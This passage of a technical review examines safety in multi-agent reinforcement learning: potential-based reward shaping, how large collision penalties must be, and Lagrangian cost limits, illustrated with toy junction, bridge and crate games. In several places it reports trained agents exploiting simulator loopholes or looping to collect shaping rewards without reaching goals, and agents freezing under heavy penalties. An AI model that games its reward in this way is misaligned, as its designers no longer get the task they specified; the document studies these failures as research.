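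This condition is important for safety because a crash often ends the episode. If the crash state has a potential of −7 and a safe finish has 0, the cars never get the lost points back, so the shaping term acts as an ordinary crash penalty and can change the equilibria. If both have a potential of 0, shaping adds the same reward for a crash on the last step as for a safe finish. The designer therefore has to choose between guaranteeing unchanged equilibria and penalizing the crash. The factory rewards of Ritz and colleagues lack the guarantee, since agents never got back the points they lost for breaking rules.

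Ma and colleagues set the final potential to zero in their own method, which trains teams in a football simulator. A program draws the current state of the match as an image, and a model trained on images and captions scores how well the image fits an instruction, such as "attack cooperatively". This score is the potential. During training, a larger model uses replays to select the next instruction. Ma and colleagues report that their teams won more often and played more in line with human common sense.

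One reason for developing the method was that existing algorithms find loopholes in the simulator. But if exploiting a loophole is an equilibrium under the match reward, it is still an equilibrium with the potentials added. The shaping may make agents less likely to find the loophole, but it doesn't reduce what they gain by exploiting it.

### Potentials that depend on actions

A potential that depends only on the state cannot respond to a dangerous combination of actions until the state has changed. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2021), in *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use potentials that depend on the observations and actions of all the agents. In the version they call look-ahead advice, the term for agent i is

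Fᵢ = γΦᵢ(next state, next joint action) − Φᵢ(current state, current joint action)

As before, all the potentials but one cancel, but the remaining one now depends on the agents' first joint action. The shaping therefore changes which action looks best, unless the agent adds that potential back when comparing actions.

Omitting this correction could cause crashes at the junction. Suppose the designer gives "both drive on" a potential of −7 to discourage it, gives every other joint action 0, and ends the game after one move. The shaping term subtracts the potential of the current joint action, so a crash earns each car 0 − (−7) = 7. Driving on then earns 7 whatever the other car does, while giving way earns at most 6, so crashing becomes the only equilibrium. Adding the −7 back restores the original game, including its randomising equilibrium.

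Xiao and colleagues build the correction into the agents' policy updates. On three simulated tasks with infrequent rewards, agents with their shaping learned faster and received more reward than agents without it. They prove that the policies learned with the shaping are locally optimal in the original game, meaning no small change would improve them. The proof assumes that every agent knows the others' actions and that the value estimates are linear functions of known features. The second assumption does not generally hold for deep neural networks.

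### Turning an ordinary reward into a potential

It is usually easier to write a collision penalty than a good potential function. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to convert one into the other for a single agent. Let R† be the extra reward that the designer wants to give, such as −7 for a collision. While the agent learns its task, a second set of value estimates Φ learns from the opposite reward, −R†. Once these estimates are accurate, they satisfy on average

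Φ(s, a) = −R† + γΦ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the agent's next action. Rearranging gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†

The left side has the form of potential-based shaping, and the right side is the reward the designer wanted. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the best policy would stay the same as long as Φ started at zero. In a 20 × 20 grid, an agent that had a bonus for moving right or down added directly to its reward collected bonuses instead of going to its goal. With the bonus converted to potential-based form, the agent reached the goal and learned faster than it did without any bonus.

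There is reason to doubt this result. If the shaping gives the agent R† at every step, the agent maximises the task reward plus R†, which can have a different best policy from the task reward alone.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2020) identified the error. When the agent compares actions at time t, the potential left over from the sum is the current estimate Φₜ(s, a), but the original proof used the initial estimate Φ₀(s, a). The current estimate differs between actions and is generally no longer zero once learning has begun, so an agent that ignores it can settle on a worse policy. The original experiments did not reveal this because they did not test whether misleading advice could change the final policy.

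Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restores the guarantee, but with the correction, good advice no longer sped up learning. They instead propose pushing the agent's choices towards the advice early in training and gradually reducing the push to zero. This method leaves the best policy unchanged, and it sped up learning in their experiments.

All of this work concerns single agents, but a guarantee that fails for one agent also fails for several, since one agent is the simplest case. The proposed replacement also has a drawback for safety, because the advice to be cautious no longer has any direct effect by the end of training, and agents keep only the caution that the task reward supports.

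### What ARMS proves about learned shaping

Abboud and Gal's ARMS instead learns the shaping from the agents' own experience. A neural network compares pairs of short runs and learns to give more reward to the run that earned more task reward. The agents then train on the network's reward in place of the task reward. This is useful when task rewards are rare, because the network can give feedback at every step.

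Using the learned reward provably preserves the Nash equilibria under certain conditions. For each agent, with the other agents' policies fixed, the learned reward must rank all possible runs exactly as the task reward does. The rewards and the environment must also be deterministic, so that the same joint action in the same state always has the same result.

The proof also assumes that the other agents behave deterministically, although the paper allows randomised policies. In the junction example, if a learned reward raised the payoff for driving on while the other car gives way from 7 to 20 and left the other payoffs alone, the order of the outcomes would stay the same for each car. The two equilibria in which one car gives way would also remain. But in the randomising equilibrium, each car would drive on with probability 7/8 instead of 1/3, and the crash rate would rise from one in nine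 to more than three in four. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it preserves the differences between returns as well as their order.

In practice, ARMS does not meet the main condition exactly either. Training only encourages the network to agree with the task reward, and the network's input is limited to each agent's local view. Abboud and Gal present the theorem as the motivation for their design.

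The tests of ARMS used a grid where agents repeatedly travel to new goals. The task reward pays agents for progress along their routes and has no separate penalty for collisions. The table shows collisions per time step on 50 maps not seen in training, for agents trained with IPPO, a common independent-learning algorithm. The potential-based shaping used distance on the grid.

| Agents | No shaping | Potential-based | ARMS |
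|---|---|---|---|
| **8** | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.08 |
| **16** | 2.88 | 2.96 | 1.96 |
| **32** | 7.77 | 6.62 | 4.27 |

ARMS reduced collisions by 21% with 8 agents and 45% with 32, compared with no shaping. Distance-based potentials made little difference except with 32 agents. Neither method needed a safety term to reduce collisions, because agents that block each other make less progress and so earn less task reward.

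It is unclear whether the agents with fewer collisions also reached more goals than the others, because Abboud and Gal report goal rates only for ARMS and only on the training map. In earlier runs with little exploration, ARMS agents moved back and forth to collect rewards and almost never reached their goals. With more exploration, 16 agents together reached about 0.03 goals per time step, up from 0.002.

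## How large must a penalty be to rule out an unsafe joint action?

Potential-based shaping cannot remove an unsafe equilibrium, so removing one requires a penalty that changes the game. The size of that penalty depends on its purpose. A fairly small penalty may be enough to make the unsafe joint action a bad outcome for the team, but a larger one may be needed to give each agent a reason to abandon it, and in some games no penalty for the harm is large enough to do that.

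### Thresholds in a two-agent game

Alatur and colleagues describe a game in which two agents each choose action 1 or action 2 and receive the same reward. The unsafe joint action is for both to choose action 2, which costs each agent λ:

| | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | 3 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 2** | 2 | 4 − λ (unsafe) |

The thresholds below are plain arithmetic on these payoffs and not results from the paper.

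If λ is below 1, the unsafe pair yields a reward above 3 and is the team's best choice. If λ is between 1 and 2, the safe pair is best, but the unsafe pair still yields more than 2. An agent whose partner chooses action 2 would therefore get less reward by switching to action 1, so the unsafe pair remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds 2. A designer who checked only that safe behaviour scores best could choose λ = 1.5 and leave the unsafe equilibrium in place.

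Whether learners end up there depends on how they expect their partner to behave. If the partner chooses action 1 with probability q, the expected rewards are

action 1: 3q + 2(1 − q)

action 2: 2q + (4 − λ)(1 − q)

For λ below 2, action 1 is better when q is above (2 − λ)/(3 − λ), which is two-thirds with no penalty and one-third at λ = 1.5. A penalty below 2 is still useful because it widens the range of starting points from which learners move towards the safe pair. But agents that first learned the task without the penalty may already choose action 2 nearly every time, and at λ = 1.5 they would keep doing so. Adding penalties partway through training, as Ritz and colleagues did in their simulated factory, carries this risk.

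A convergence guarantee would not rule out the unsafe pair. Alatur and colleagues prove that subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from every agent's reward turns their constrained game into an ordinary Markov potential game, in which a single function tracks what any agent gains by changing its policy (this is unrelated to potential-based shaping). Some methods for independent learners provably reach an equilibrium in these games, but when λ is between 1 and 2, the unsafe pair is also an equilibrium. At λ = 1 the two pairs tie, which causes problems for methods that adjust the weight during training.

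Agents that start by choosing at random (q = 1/2) move towards the safe pair once λ exceeds 1, which is also when the safe pair becomes the team's best outcome. The two thresholds coincide only because both agents get 2 whenever they choose differently. Suppose instead that an agent choosing action 1 alone gets 1, while its partner still gets 2. The safe pair is still best for the team once λ exceeds 1, but agents that start at random move towards it only once λ exceeds 2, and the unsafe pair remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds 3.

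In a symmetric game like this one, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice against a partner who chooses between the two actions by coin flip. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) lists as a pitfall of multi-agent learning that noisy independent learners select the risk-dominant equilibrium even when another equilibrium gives every agent a higher reward.

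At the junction, the equilibrium in which both cars randomise exists for every crash penalty λ. Its crash rate is 1/(3 + λ)², so reducing the rate to one in a million requires a penalty of 997, and no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

### A bridge where no fixed penalty is enough

Suppose three agents want to cross a bridge that fails if two or more of them are on it. An agent receives a reward of 1 for crossing and 0 for waiting. If the bridge fails, every agent loses λ, including any that waited. The table shows one agent's reward under this penalty and under an alternative in which every agent loses λ for each agent on the bridge beyond the first.

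| Others crossing | Failure penalty: cross | Failure penalty: wait | Penalty per extra agent: cross | Penalty per extra agent: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **1** | 1 − λ | 0 | 1 − λ | 0 |
| **2** | 1 − λ | −λ | 1 − 2λ | −λ |

Under the failure penalty, an agent whose two partners both cross does better by crossing too, because the bridge fails and the agent loses λ either way, but crossing earns it 1. "All cross" is therefore an equilibrium at every λ, however large, although the team would do better with a single agent crossing whenever λ exceeds 2/3.

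A penalty discourages an action only to the extent that the agent's own choice changes the penalty. If every agent is penalized λ for each extra agent on the bridge, an agent that withdraws when all three are crossing reduces everyone's penalty from 2λ to λ. When λ exceeds 1, withdrawing gives that agent a higher reward than crossing, so "all cross" is no longer an equilibrium. Penalizing only the agents on the bridge would also remove this equilibrium, though how to divide a penalty among agents is a separate design question.

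The penalty per extra agent doesn't remove every unsafe equilibrium. At λ = 10, there is still one in which each agent independently crosses about 5% of the time and the bridge fails about 0.8% of the time.

The failure penalty can discourage learning agents from crossing even though "all cross" is still an equilibrium. If all three agents cross with the same probability p, one agent's decision affects the bridge only when exactly one of the other two is crossing, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). At λ = 10, waiting is better whenever p is between about 5% and 95%, so agents that start at random would learn to cross less. Agents that had already learned to cross nearly every time would keep doing it. If λ is below 2, crossing is better whatever p is, and even agents that start at random end up on the bridge together.

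### The smallest sufficient penalty for one agent

For a single agent, the problem has a much neater answer. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty that makes the agent's best policy as safe as possible, whatever the task rewards. They consider tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state, and define a "Minmax penalty":

penalty = (R_max − R_min) × D / C

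R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a step. D, the diameter, is the longest time that any policy takes on average to end the task. C, the controllability, is the smallest difference that choosing one policy over another makes to the chance of ending safely. (If the formula gives a reward less severe than R_min, the unsafe state gets R_min instead.)

By being unsafe, the agent could gain at most the reward range times D in task reward. Dividing this bound by C accounts for chance. A careful policy that lowers the risk of harm by only 10 percentage points avoids the penalty one extra time in ten, so the penalty has to be ten times as large.

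In the paper's simplest example, each step gives a reward of −1, and the agent can reach the goal in two steps or an unsafe state in one. Without an extra penalty, the agent gets a higher total reward by ending in the unsafe state. Step rewards range from −1 to 0, D is 2 and C is 1, so the formula gives a penalty of 2. This is exactly the threshold, because the agent prefers the goal once the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2.

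Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any penalty larger than the formula's value makes the best policy safe. They also claim that any smaller penalty makes it unsafe for all task rewards, which is too strong. Suppose the last step to the goal gives a reward of 1 instead of −1. The formula then gives a penalty of 4, but a penalty of 3 is already enough, since the total reward is 0 for the safe route and −3 for the unsafe one. The formula is better read as giving a penalty that is large enough but sometimes larger than necessary.

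An agent rarely knows D or C, so the practical method uses the gap between the highest and lowest state values that the agent has estimated so far. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested it in a grid with a pool of lava, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's own. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. The learned penalty also grew when more moves were random. In a harder navigation task, the agent failed far less often than agents trained with three standard algorithms, two of which used cost limits, but it also earned less task reward. The method covers only unsafe states that end the task and treats them all as equally bad.

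The theorem also assumes that the agent ends up acting optimally. Many current algorithms instead reward agents for acting somewhat randomly, with a number called the temperature controlling how random they are. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that the smallest sufficient penalty then depends on the temperature as well as on the task reward and discount factor. Any fixed penalty becomes too small if the temperature is high enough. However, setting an enormous penalty as a precaution can make the value estimates of neural networks numerically unstable.

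### Why the formula doesn't carry over to several agents

If the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem and the formula applies. But D and C then depend on those policies, so the sufficient penalty changes as the other agents learn, and a value calculated early in training may be too small later.

A more basic problem arises in the bridge example when two agents always cross. The third agent's choice then makes no difference to whether the bridge fails, so that agent's controllability is zero and the formula divides by zero. The theorem excludes such cases. Its definition of a safe policy would also count even crossing as "safe" here, because every policy available to the third agent gives the same chance of failure.

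A designer could instead treat the whole team as one agent that chooses joint actions. The formula might then give a penalty that makes the team's best joint policy safe, but independent learners might not find that policy. In the two-agent game, λ = 1.5 is enough for a central planner, but independent learners can still settle on the unsafe pair. Garrido-Merchán makes the general point that treating a game with shared payoffs as a single-agent problem preserves the best achievable value but loses the information about which joint action the agents will select.

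### What a large penalty does to learning

A designer might respond to all this by making the penalty huge. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, used a "penalty game" to show what this can cost. To make it concrete, imagine two robots that can carry a crate out through the left door or the right door, or leave it and move small parcels instead. Both robots receive the same reward:

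| | Left door | Parcels | Right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left door** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Parcels** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Right door** | k | 0 | 10 |

If the robots head for different doors, they drop the crate and receive k, which is zero or negative. The two best outcomes are safe, and making k more negative doesn't change their rewards.

The size of the penalty k does change what the robots experience while they explore. Against a partner that picks each action a third of the time, heading for the left door has an expected reward of (10 + k)/3, and moving parcels has 2/3. Moving parcels is better once k is below −8. At k = −100, the left door has an expected reward of −30, so both robots soon avoid both doors. Each then has even less reason to try a door, because its partner is no longer there to help.

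Claus and Boutilier conclude that with a penalty of k = −100, the agents are almost certain to settle on the outcome worth 2. In simulations with 100 trials per setting, larger penalties made the agents less likely to reach an outcome worth 10. This was true both for independent learners and for learners that observed their partner's actions and estimated the value of every joint action. Even an agent that knows the crate is worth 10 will avoid it if its partner has seldom been at the right door.

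Robots that only move parcels never drop a crate, which would satisfy someone who cares only about dropped crates. But they also never learn to reach another safe outcome that is worth five times as much. In other settings the cautious action could itself be dangerous, for example if cars learned to stop on a motorway.

Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralisation. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as agents adapting too cautiously to noisy or misaligned partners. The paper reviews remedies that make agents more optimistic, often by giving less weight to bad results. Claus and Boutilier tried several such remedies in the penalty game with k = −10. Agents that valued each action by its best possible outcome did poorly because they couldn't agree on a door. Agents that also considered how likely their partner was to cooperate reached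 an outcome worth 10 every time.

However, optimism can work against a safety term because it gives less weight to bad results, including penalties. At the junction, the best possible outcome is 7 for driving on and 6 for giving way. Two cars that valued each action by its best possible outcome would both drive on, however large the crash penalty.

More recent algorithms have the same weakness. In *Action-Graph Policies*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) gave each of six agents a private number and rewarded the team with 1 if exactly the two agents with the highest numbers acted, and −1 otherwise. Several standard algorithms succeeded in 23–45% of episodes. Gupta and colleagues then added a penalty of 0.5 whenever two agents with similar numbers both acted, and all of these algorithms succeeded substantially less often. The right pair still earned at least 0.5 and any other choice at most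 −1, so the penalty made the right behaviour harder to learn even though it gave a team that knew all the numbers no reason to act differently.

Their own method succeeded about 96% of the time with or without the penalty. It lets agents exchange information about their available actions before choosing, but a designer can't always arrange that exchange.

### Agents that freeze

At its most extreme, an over-cautious agent does nothing. Most of the clear recent examples involve a single agent, so a partner's behaviour cannot explain the inaction. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trained an agent with a method that keeps costs below a limit, and treats lowering the limit as essentially equivalent to raising the penalty for failure. Lower limits led to fewer failures and more conservative behaviour, and at a limit of 0.01 the agent learned not to move. The paper attributes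 this to heavy penalties early in training, which teach the agent a caution it struggles to unlearn later.

*Trajectory First* (2025) found the same failure as in the penalty game, but with a robot that had to press a button instead of coordinating with a partner. After a large increase in the collision penalty, policies trained with an existing method never touched the button. The paper's own method starts training from movements that already earn high rewards, and all of its policies solved the task with the same penalty. Pressing the button was therefore still possible and worthwhile, but the existing method had failed to learn it.

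There is less evidence from teams. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained two four-legged robots to carry a load through a gate, warns that a large safety penalty may make robots wander about instead of advancing. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) varied the size of a penalty in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and tested how well agents worked with partners they hadn't trained with. Agents did worst without a penalty in every kitchen layout. Performance improved as the penalty grew, then declined when it became too large. That penalty was for poor coordination rather than physical danger, but the result suggests that a moderate penalty works best.

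A penalty need not make agents timid. *Coordination Matters* (2026) trained five agents to share out 12 tasks on a grid, and subtracted 1 from the reward for each agent that lost out when several went for the same task. Conflicts fell by 22.4% and 11.7% under two algorithms, but by only 3.8% for independent Q-learners. The task reward changed by less than 0.4% under all three. The experiment compared only weights of 0 and 1, so a larger penalty might have reduced conflicts further.

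A large penalty does not necessarily stop a team from acting. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents to cross a grid on conflicting paths, with a large penalty for colliding and a small one for every step. One agent learned to go straight to its target, and the other learned to wait or step aside. Which agent took the direct route depended on which happened to reach its target first during training.

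This is the junction game again, and the agents reached one of its two safe equilibria. The penalty only needs to exceed what an agent loses by getting out of the way, which is small here. Each agent can also avoid the crash on its own, whereas the robots in the penalty game can move the crate only if both choose the same door.

### Changing the form of the penalty instead of its size

When a penalty isn't working, making it larger may be the wrong fix. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it could not observe. With only a collision penalty, the arm learned to pass very close to the pillars, with a smallest clearance of 9.6 millimetres, because near misses weren't penalised and detours took time. With pillars thicker than those in training, its rate of reaching the goal without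 a collision fell below 10% at the largest size.

Raising the collision penalty 25 to 50 times produced a safety margin in only one or two training runs out of ten. A graded term that penalised the arm for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar did so reliably. The smallest clearance rose to 47.9 millimetres, and the arm reached its goal safely more than 88% of the time at every pillar size, although its path was about 19% longer. (Despite the word "potential" in its title, the method does not use potential-based shaping, and it changes the best policy on purpose.)

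This was one arm on one simulated task, with no other agents learning. But the collision penalty failed for much the same reason as the failure penalty on the bridge. When the arm is outside the pillar, moving a centimetre further away doesn't change its penalty, and when all three agents are crossing, the penalty stays the same if one of them withdraws. Multiplying the penalty leaves both differences at zero.

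## Can a penalty weight that adjusts during training enforce a safety limit?

A designer rarely knows the payoffs well enough to calculate how large a penalty has to be. With a Lagrangian method, the designer instead sets a cost limit, and training raises the penalty weight λ while the agents exceed the limit and lowers it while they stay below it.

At the junction, for example, a designer who will accept one crash in a hundred doesn't need to know that this requires a crash penalty of 7. If the cars keep to the randomising equilibrium, λ rises until it reaches 7.

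### The two alternating updates

If the agents in a constrained Markov game share one reward and α is their cost limit, the problem is

maximise expected return, subject to expected total cost ≤ α

Some games in which agents have different rewards have a potential function, which tracks what any agent gains by changing its policy. For these games, Alatur and colleagues replace the return with the potential function and prove that a joint policy that maximises it within the limit is a Nash equilibrium of the constrained game.

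A Lagrangian method combines the return and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = expected return + λ × (α − expected total cost)

Training then alternates between two updates:

1. **Policies:** keep λ fixed and train the agents to maximise L.
2. **Weight:** measure the cost of the new policies and set λ to max(0, λ + β × (cost − α)), where β is a step size.

Designers often also cap the penalty weight λ. *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) analyses a capped version in which the policy update only has to come close to the maximum.

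The term λα is the same for every policy, so the policy update is ordinary reward shaping with the fixed penalty λc. When agents have different rewards and there are several costs, as in the result of Alatur and colleagues, agent i trains on

shaped rᵢ = rᵢ − λ₁c₁ − λ₂c₂ − …

Every agent loses the full weighted cost, whoever caused it.

Each policy update therefore has the same weaknesses as a fixed penalty. On the bridge, where no failure penalty is large enough, agents that had all learned to cross would keep crossing while λ rose to its cap, or indefinitely if it had none.

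### Why the method works in principle for one agent

For any penalty weight λ, the highest possible L is at least the best return within the limit, because the penalty term never lowers L for a policy that respects the limit. The duality gap is the smallest difference between these two values over all λ. If the gap is zero, then for some λ the best policy within the limit also maximizes the shaped reward.

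Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero for a single agent if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the limits. Their proof uses the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking each action in each state. The expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, a third policy has shares that are the average of theirs, so its return and cost are also the averages of theirs.

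On a graph of return against cost, the achievable points therefore form a convex shape. A straight line can touch this shape at the best point within the limit, and the slope of that line is the right λ.

Paternain and colleagues also show that a neural network performs almost as well as an unrestricted policy if it can approximate any policy closely enough. They argue that choosing the weights by hand can be as hard as solving the learning problem, because there is no simple relation between a weight and the cost of the policy it produces.

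### The gap in the two-agent game

The argument fails when several agents randomise separately. Alatur and colleagues show this with the two-agent game from the previous section. Each agent gets 3 for the safe pair, 2 for a mismatch and 4 for the unsafe pair (both choosing action 2). The unsafe pair has a cost of 1 and the cost limit is 1/2, so the agents may choose the unsafe pair at most half the time.

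Suppose the agents choose action 2 with probabilities p and q, each using its own source of randomness. Then

expected reward = 3 − p − q + 3pq, with pq ≤ 1/2

The best they can do is p = q ≈ 0.71, which gives an expected reward of about 3.09. They choose the unsafe pair half the time, which is the most the limit allows, but they also choose different actions about 41% of the time and then get a reward of only 2.

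The Lagrangian never favours this policy. At every λ, the highest L comes from one of the two matching pairs:

| λ | L for the safe pair | L for the unsafe pair |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3 | 4 |
| **0.5** | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| **1** | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **1.5** | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| **2** | 4 | 3 |

The maximum of L over policies is smallest at λ = 1, where it is 3.5, so the duality gap is about 0.41. The policy worth 3.09 does not maximize the shaped reward at any weight. Solving the weighted problem gives either the safe pair, which earns slightly less than the agents could get, or the unsafe pair, which breaks the limit every time.

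A shared coin would close the gap. If both agents choose action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails, they never mismatch, so they get 3.5 on average and stay within the limit. This is a correlated policy, whereas agents that randomise separately have a product policy. Alatur and colleagues point out that a single large agent choosing joint actions could use the correlated policy, but nobody can split that policy into independent ones. (The shared coin doesn't make the agents any safer. They choose the unsafe pair half the time with or without it, and the coin only raises what they earn.)

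### What the weight does during training

Suppose each policy update in this game finds the best joint policy for the team, and β is 0.2. While λ is below 1, the agents choose the unsafe pair, whose cost exceeds the limit by 1/2, so λ rises by 0.1 per round. After about ten rounds, λ passes 1 and the agents switch to the safe pair. The cost is then 1/2 below the limit, so λ falls and the agents switch back.

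From then on they alternate. The cost averaged over these rounds is 1/2, as the designer asked. But half of the policies choose the unsafe pair every time, so a designer who stops training and deploys the latest policy may deploy one of those.

A zero gap would not prevent this. If one central controller chose both actions, it could use the coin flip, but at λ = 1 the coin flip has the same L as either pair alone, so the shaped reward gives the controller no reason to prefer it. At any other λ, the coin flip does worse than one of the pairs.

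Independent learners may behave differently. If they have settled on the unsafe pair, they stay there until λ exceeds 2, when that pair stops being an equilibrium. They then move to the safe pair and stay there even after λ gradually falls back to zero, because an agent that switched alone would get 2 instead of 3. As long as its cap is above 2, the adjusting weight succeeds here, while a fixed weight of 1.5 would have failed.

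The same two updates can therefore produce permanent alternation or lasting safety in the same game, depending on how the agents search for better policies. According to Alatur and colleagues, earlier researchers reported good experimental results with Lagrangian methods for cooperative teams but offered no theoretical guarantees. A successful run does not show that the gap is zero.

### When a gap exists, and what it costs

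Chen and colleagues prove that cooperative teams can have a duality gap. The gap is zero if at least one of the best joint policies within the limits lets the agents randomise separately or not at all. Otherwise, every best policy requires the agents to coordinate their random choices, and the gap is positive.

The difficulty comes from combining two problems that are manageable on their own. With one agent and a limit, finding the best policy is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. With a team and no limit, at least one best joint policy involves no randomness, so it doesn't matter that the agents can't coordinate their random choices. A limit can make randomness worthwhile, and if the agents must randomise separately, the equations contain products of unknowns, like pq above. Chen and colleagues know of no algorithm that solves such problems efficiently in general.

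They also work out how the gap affects training. Their guarantee covers a policy drawn at random from all the training rounds. The bound on its expected violation, multiplied by the cap on λ, has two parts:

(a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T) + 2 × duality gap

where T is the number of rounds. Training four times as long halves the first part and leaves the second unchanged. This is only an upper bound, so a particular run may do better, but the theory no longer promises that violations will disappear.

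In one of the paper's examples, with a gap of 3/4, the outcome is as bad as the bound implies. Every policy the Lagrangian method produces breaks the limits, even when each policy update is solved perfectly and the costs are measured without error.

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative without a penalty weight. In each round, if the agents are breaking a limit by more than a set tolerance, they update their policies to reduce that violation. Otherwise, they update them to increase reward. In the same example, given a suitable starting point, this method gets close to the best policy and stays within the limits from then on.

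However, the alternative also has an error term, which depends on how far the effect of a joint action differs from the sum of the agents' individual effects. This is a serious drawback when the danger comes from the agents' combined actions. A second example shows that neither method is better in general. The Lagrangian method finds the best policy in one round, while the alternative never satisfies the limit from certain starting points.

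### Two papers that report a zero gap

Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, conclude instead that the gap is zero for teams in which each agent may have different information, even though the agents randomise independently. A one-round version of the two-agent game appears to meet all their assumptions but has a gap of 0.41, so the theorem and this counterexample cannot both be right as written.

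The problem seems to lie in how the proof averages policies. For example, both agents might choose action 1 under one joint policy and action 2 under another. Averaging each agent's policy separately makes each agent flip its own coin, so all four action pairs are equally likely and the expected reward is 2.75. Averaging the outcomes of the two joint policies gives 3.5, but this requires the agents to share a coin. The proof uses the average of outcomes, even though it allows only policies in which the agents choose independently.

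The model lets agents share some observations, which suggests a practical remedy. If all the agents can see the same random signal, they can use it as a shared coin and coordinate without communicating, as drivers do with a traffic light, even though they otherwise act separately.

A similar conflict arises with *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, in which Feng, Dorothy and Fu claim that the gap is zero if each agent can bring the cost strictly below the limit on its own, whatever the others do. The two-agent game satisfies this condition, since either agent can reduce the cost to zero by choosing action 1. Feng and colleagues define an equilibrium as a product policy, but their proof needs the set of policies to contain every average of its members, which is true only if correlated policies are included. With correlated policies, the best value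 within the limit is 3.5 and the gap in this game is zero, so the conflict disappears.

The distinction also affects the training guarantee of Feng and colleagues, who state that the expected violation of a policy drawn from the training rounds shrinks towards zero. In the alternating run above, half of the policies exceed the limit by 1/2, so the expected violation stays near 1/4 however long training continues. Their convergence result is therefore not a safe basis for deploying agents that randomise separately.

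Their condition is still informative because it is about whether each agent alone can keep the group safe. It does not hold on the bridge, where one agent cannot prevent a failure if the other two cross. To check the condition, Feng and colleagues take each agent in turn, treat all the others as a single opponent that tries to make the cost as high as possible, and calculate how low the agent can keep it. If every agent can keep the cost below the limit against such an opponent, the condition holds.

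### Changing one agent at a time

The method of Alatur and colleagues starts within the limits and avoids the gap by changing one agent's policy at a time. While the other policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces a single-agent problem, for which the gap is zero. In each round, every agent works out its best change within the limits, but only the agent with the most to gain changes its policy. The process stops when no agent can gain more than a small amount.

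Every intermediate policy respects the limits, but the agents may stop before finding a better one. In the two-agent game, agents that start from the safe pair stay at a value of 3 and never find the policy worth 3.09, because neither can gain by changing alone. A designer concerned with safety would probably accept that loss.

Taking turns requires a coordinator, which may not exist when agents belong to competing companies. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, wanted a method in which each agent observes only the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the common cost. They considered running a Lagrangian method independently for each agent, but rejected it because the duality gap makes it unclear whether the agents would converge to an equilibrium that satisfies the safety limit.

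In the method Jordan and colleagues propose, all agents update at once but take small steps. Each round adds a term to both the objective and the cost constraint that grows as the policies move away from the current ones. This turns one badly shaped problem into a series of well-behaved ones, which the agents solve by switching between improving the objective and reducing the cost. Jordan and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, the agents reach an approximate equilibrium that stays within the cost limit. They illustrate the method with simple simulations of a pollution tax and an energy market.

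Algorithms for large neural networks also use the idea of taking turns. Gu, Kuba and colleagues introduced two of them, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021). In each round of MACPO:

1. The agents line up in a random order.
2. The first agent looks for a policy close to its current one that raises the expected reward and keeps its estimated cost within the limit.
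3. Each later agent does the same, taking into account the changes that earlier agents have just made.
4. An agent that can't find such a policy takes a step that only reduces its cost.

MAPPO-Lagrangian keeps the update sequence but replaces the cost check with a penalty weight that adjusts during training. It needs less computation, but an individual update may exceed the limit before the weight has adjusted enough.

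Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of MACPO never lowers the reward and, if it starts within its safety limits, never breaks them. The practical version relies on approximations, so the proof doesn't fully cover it. They report that both algorithms consistently met their limits on simulated robots, with rewards comparable to those of strong existing methods. Their formulation bases each agent's cost on the state and that agent's own action, so a dangerous combination of actions adds to the cost only after it has changed the state. Feng and colleagues note that most work on constrained Markov games has used individual costs of this kind.

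### What a limit on average cost allows

An algorithm that meets its limit can still allow rare disasters, because the limit is usually on the expected total cost. Agents that scrape a wall in every run, at a cost of 1, have the same average cost as agents that cause no harm in 99 runs out of 100 and a disaster with a cost of 100 in the other. A limit of 1 accepts both. In the two-agent game, even the best policy within the limit chooses the unsafe pair half the time.

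Discounting can also hide harm. Many of the theorems above discount costs as they do rewards. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 200 counts only about 13% as much as a crash at the start, so a limit of 0.14 on discounted cost would permit agents that always crash at step 200.

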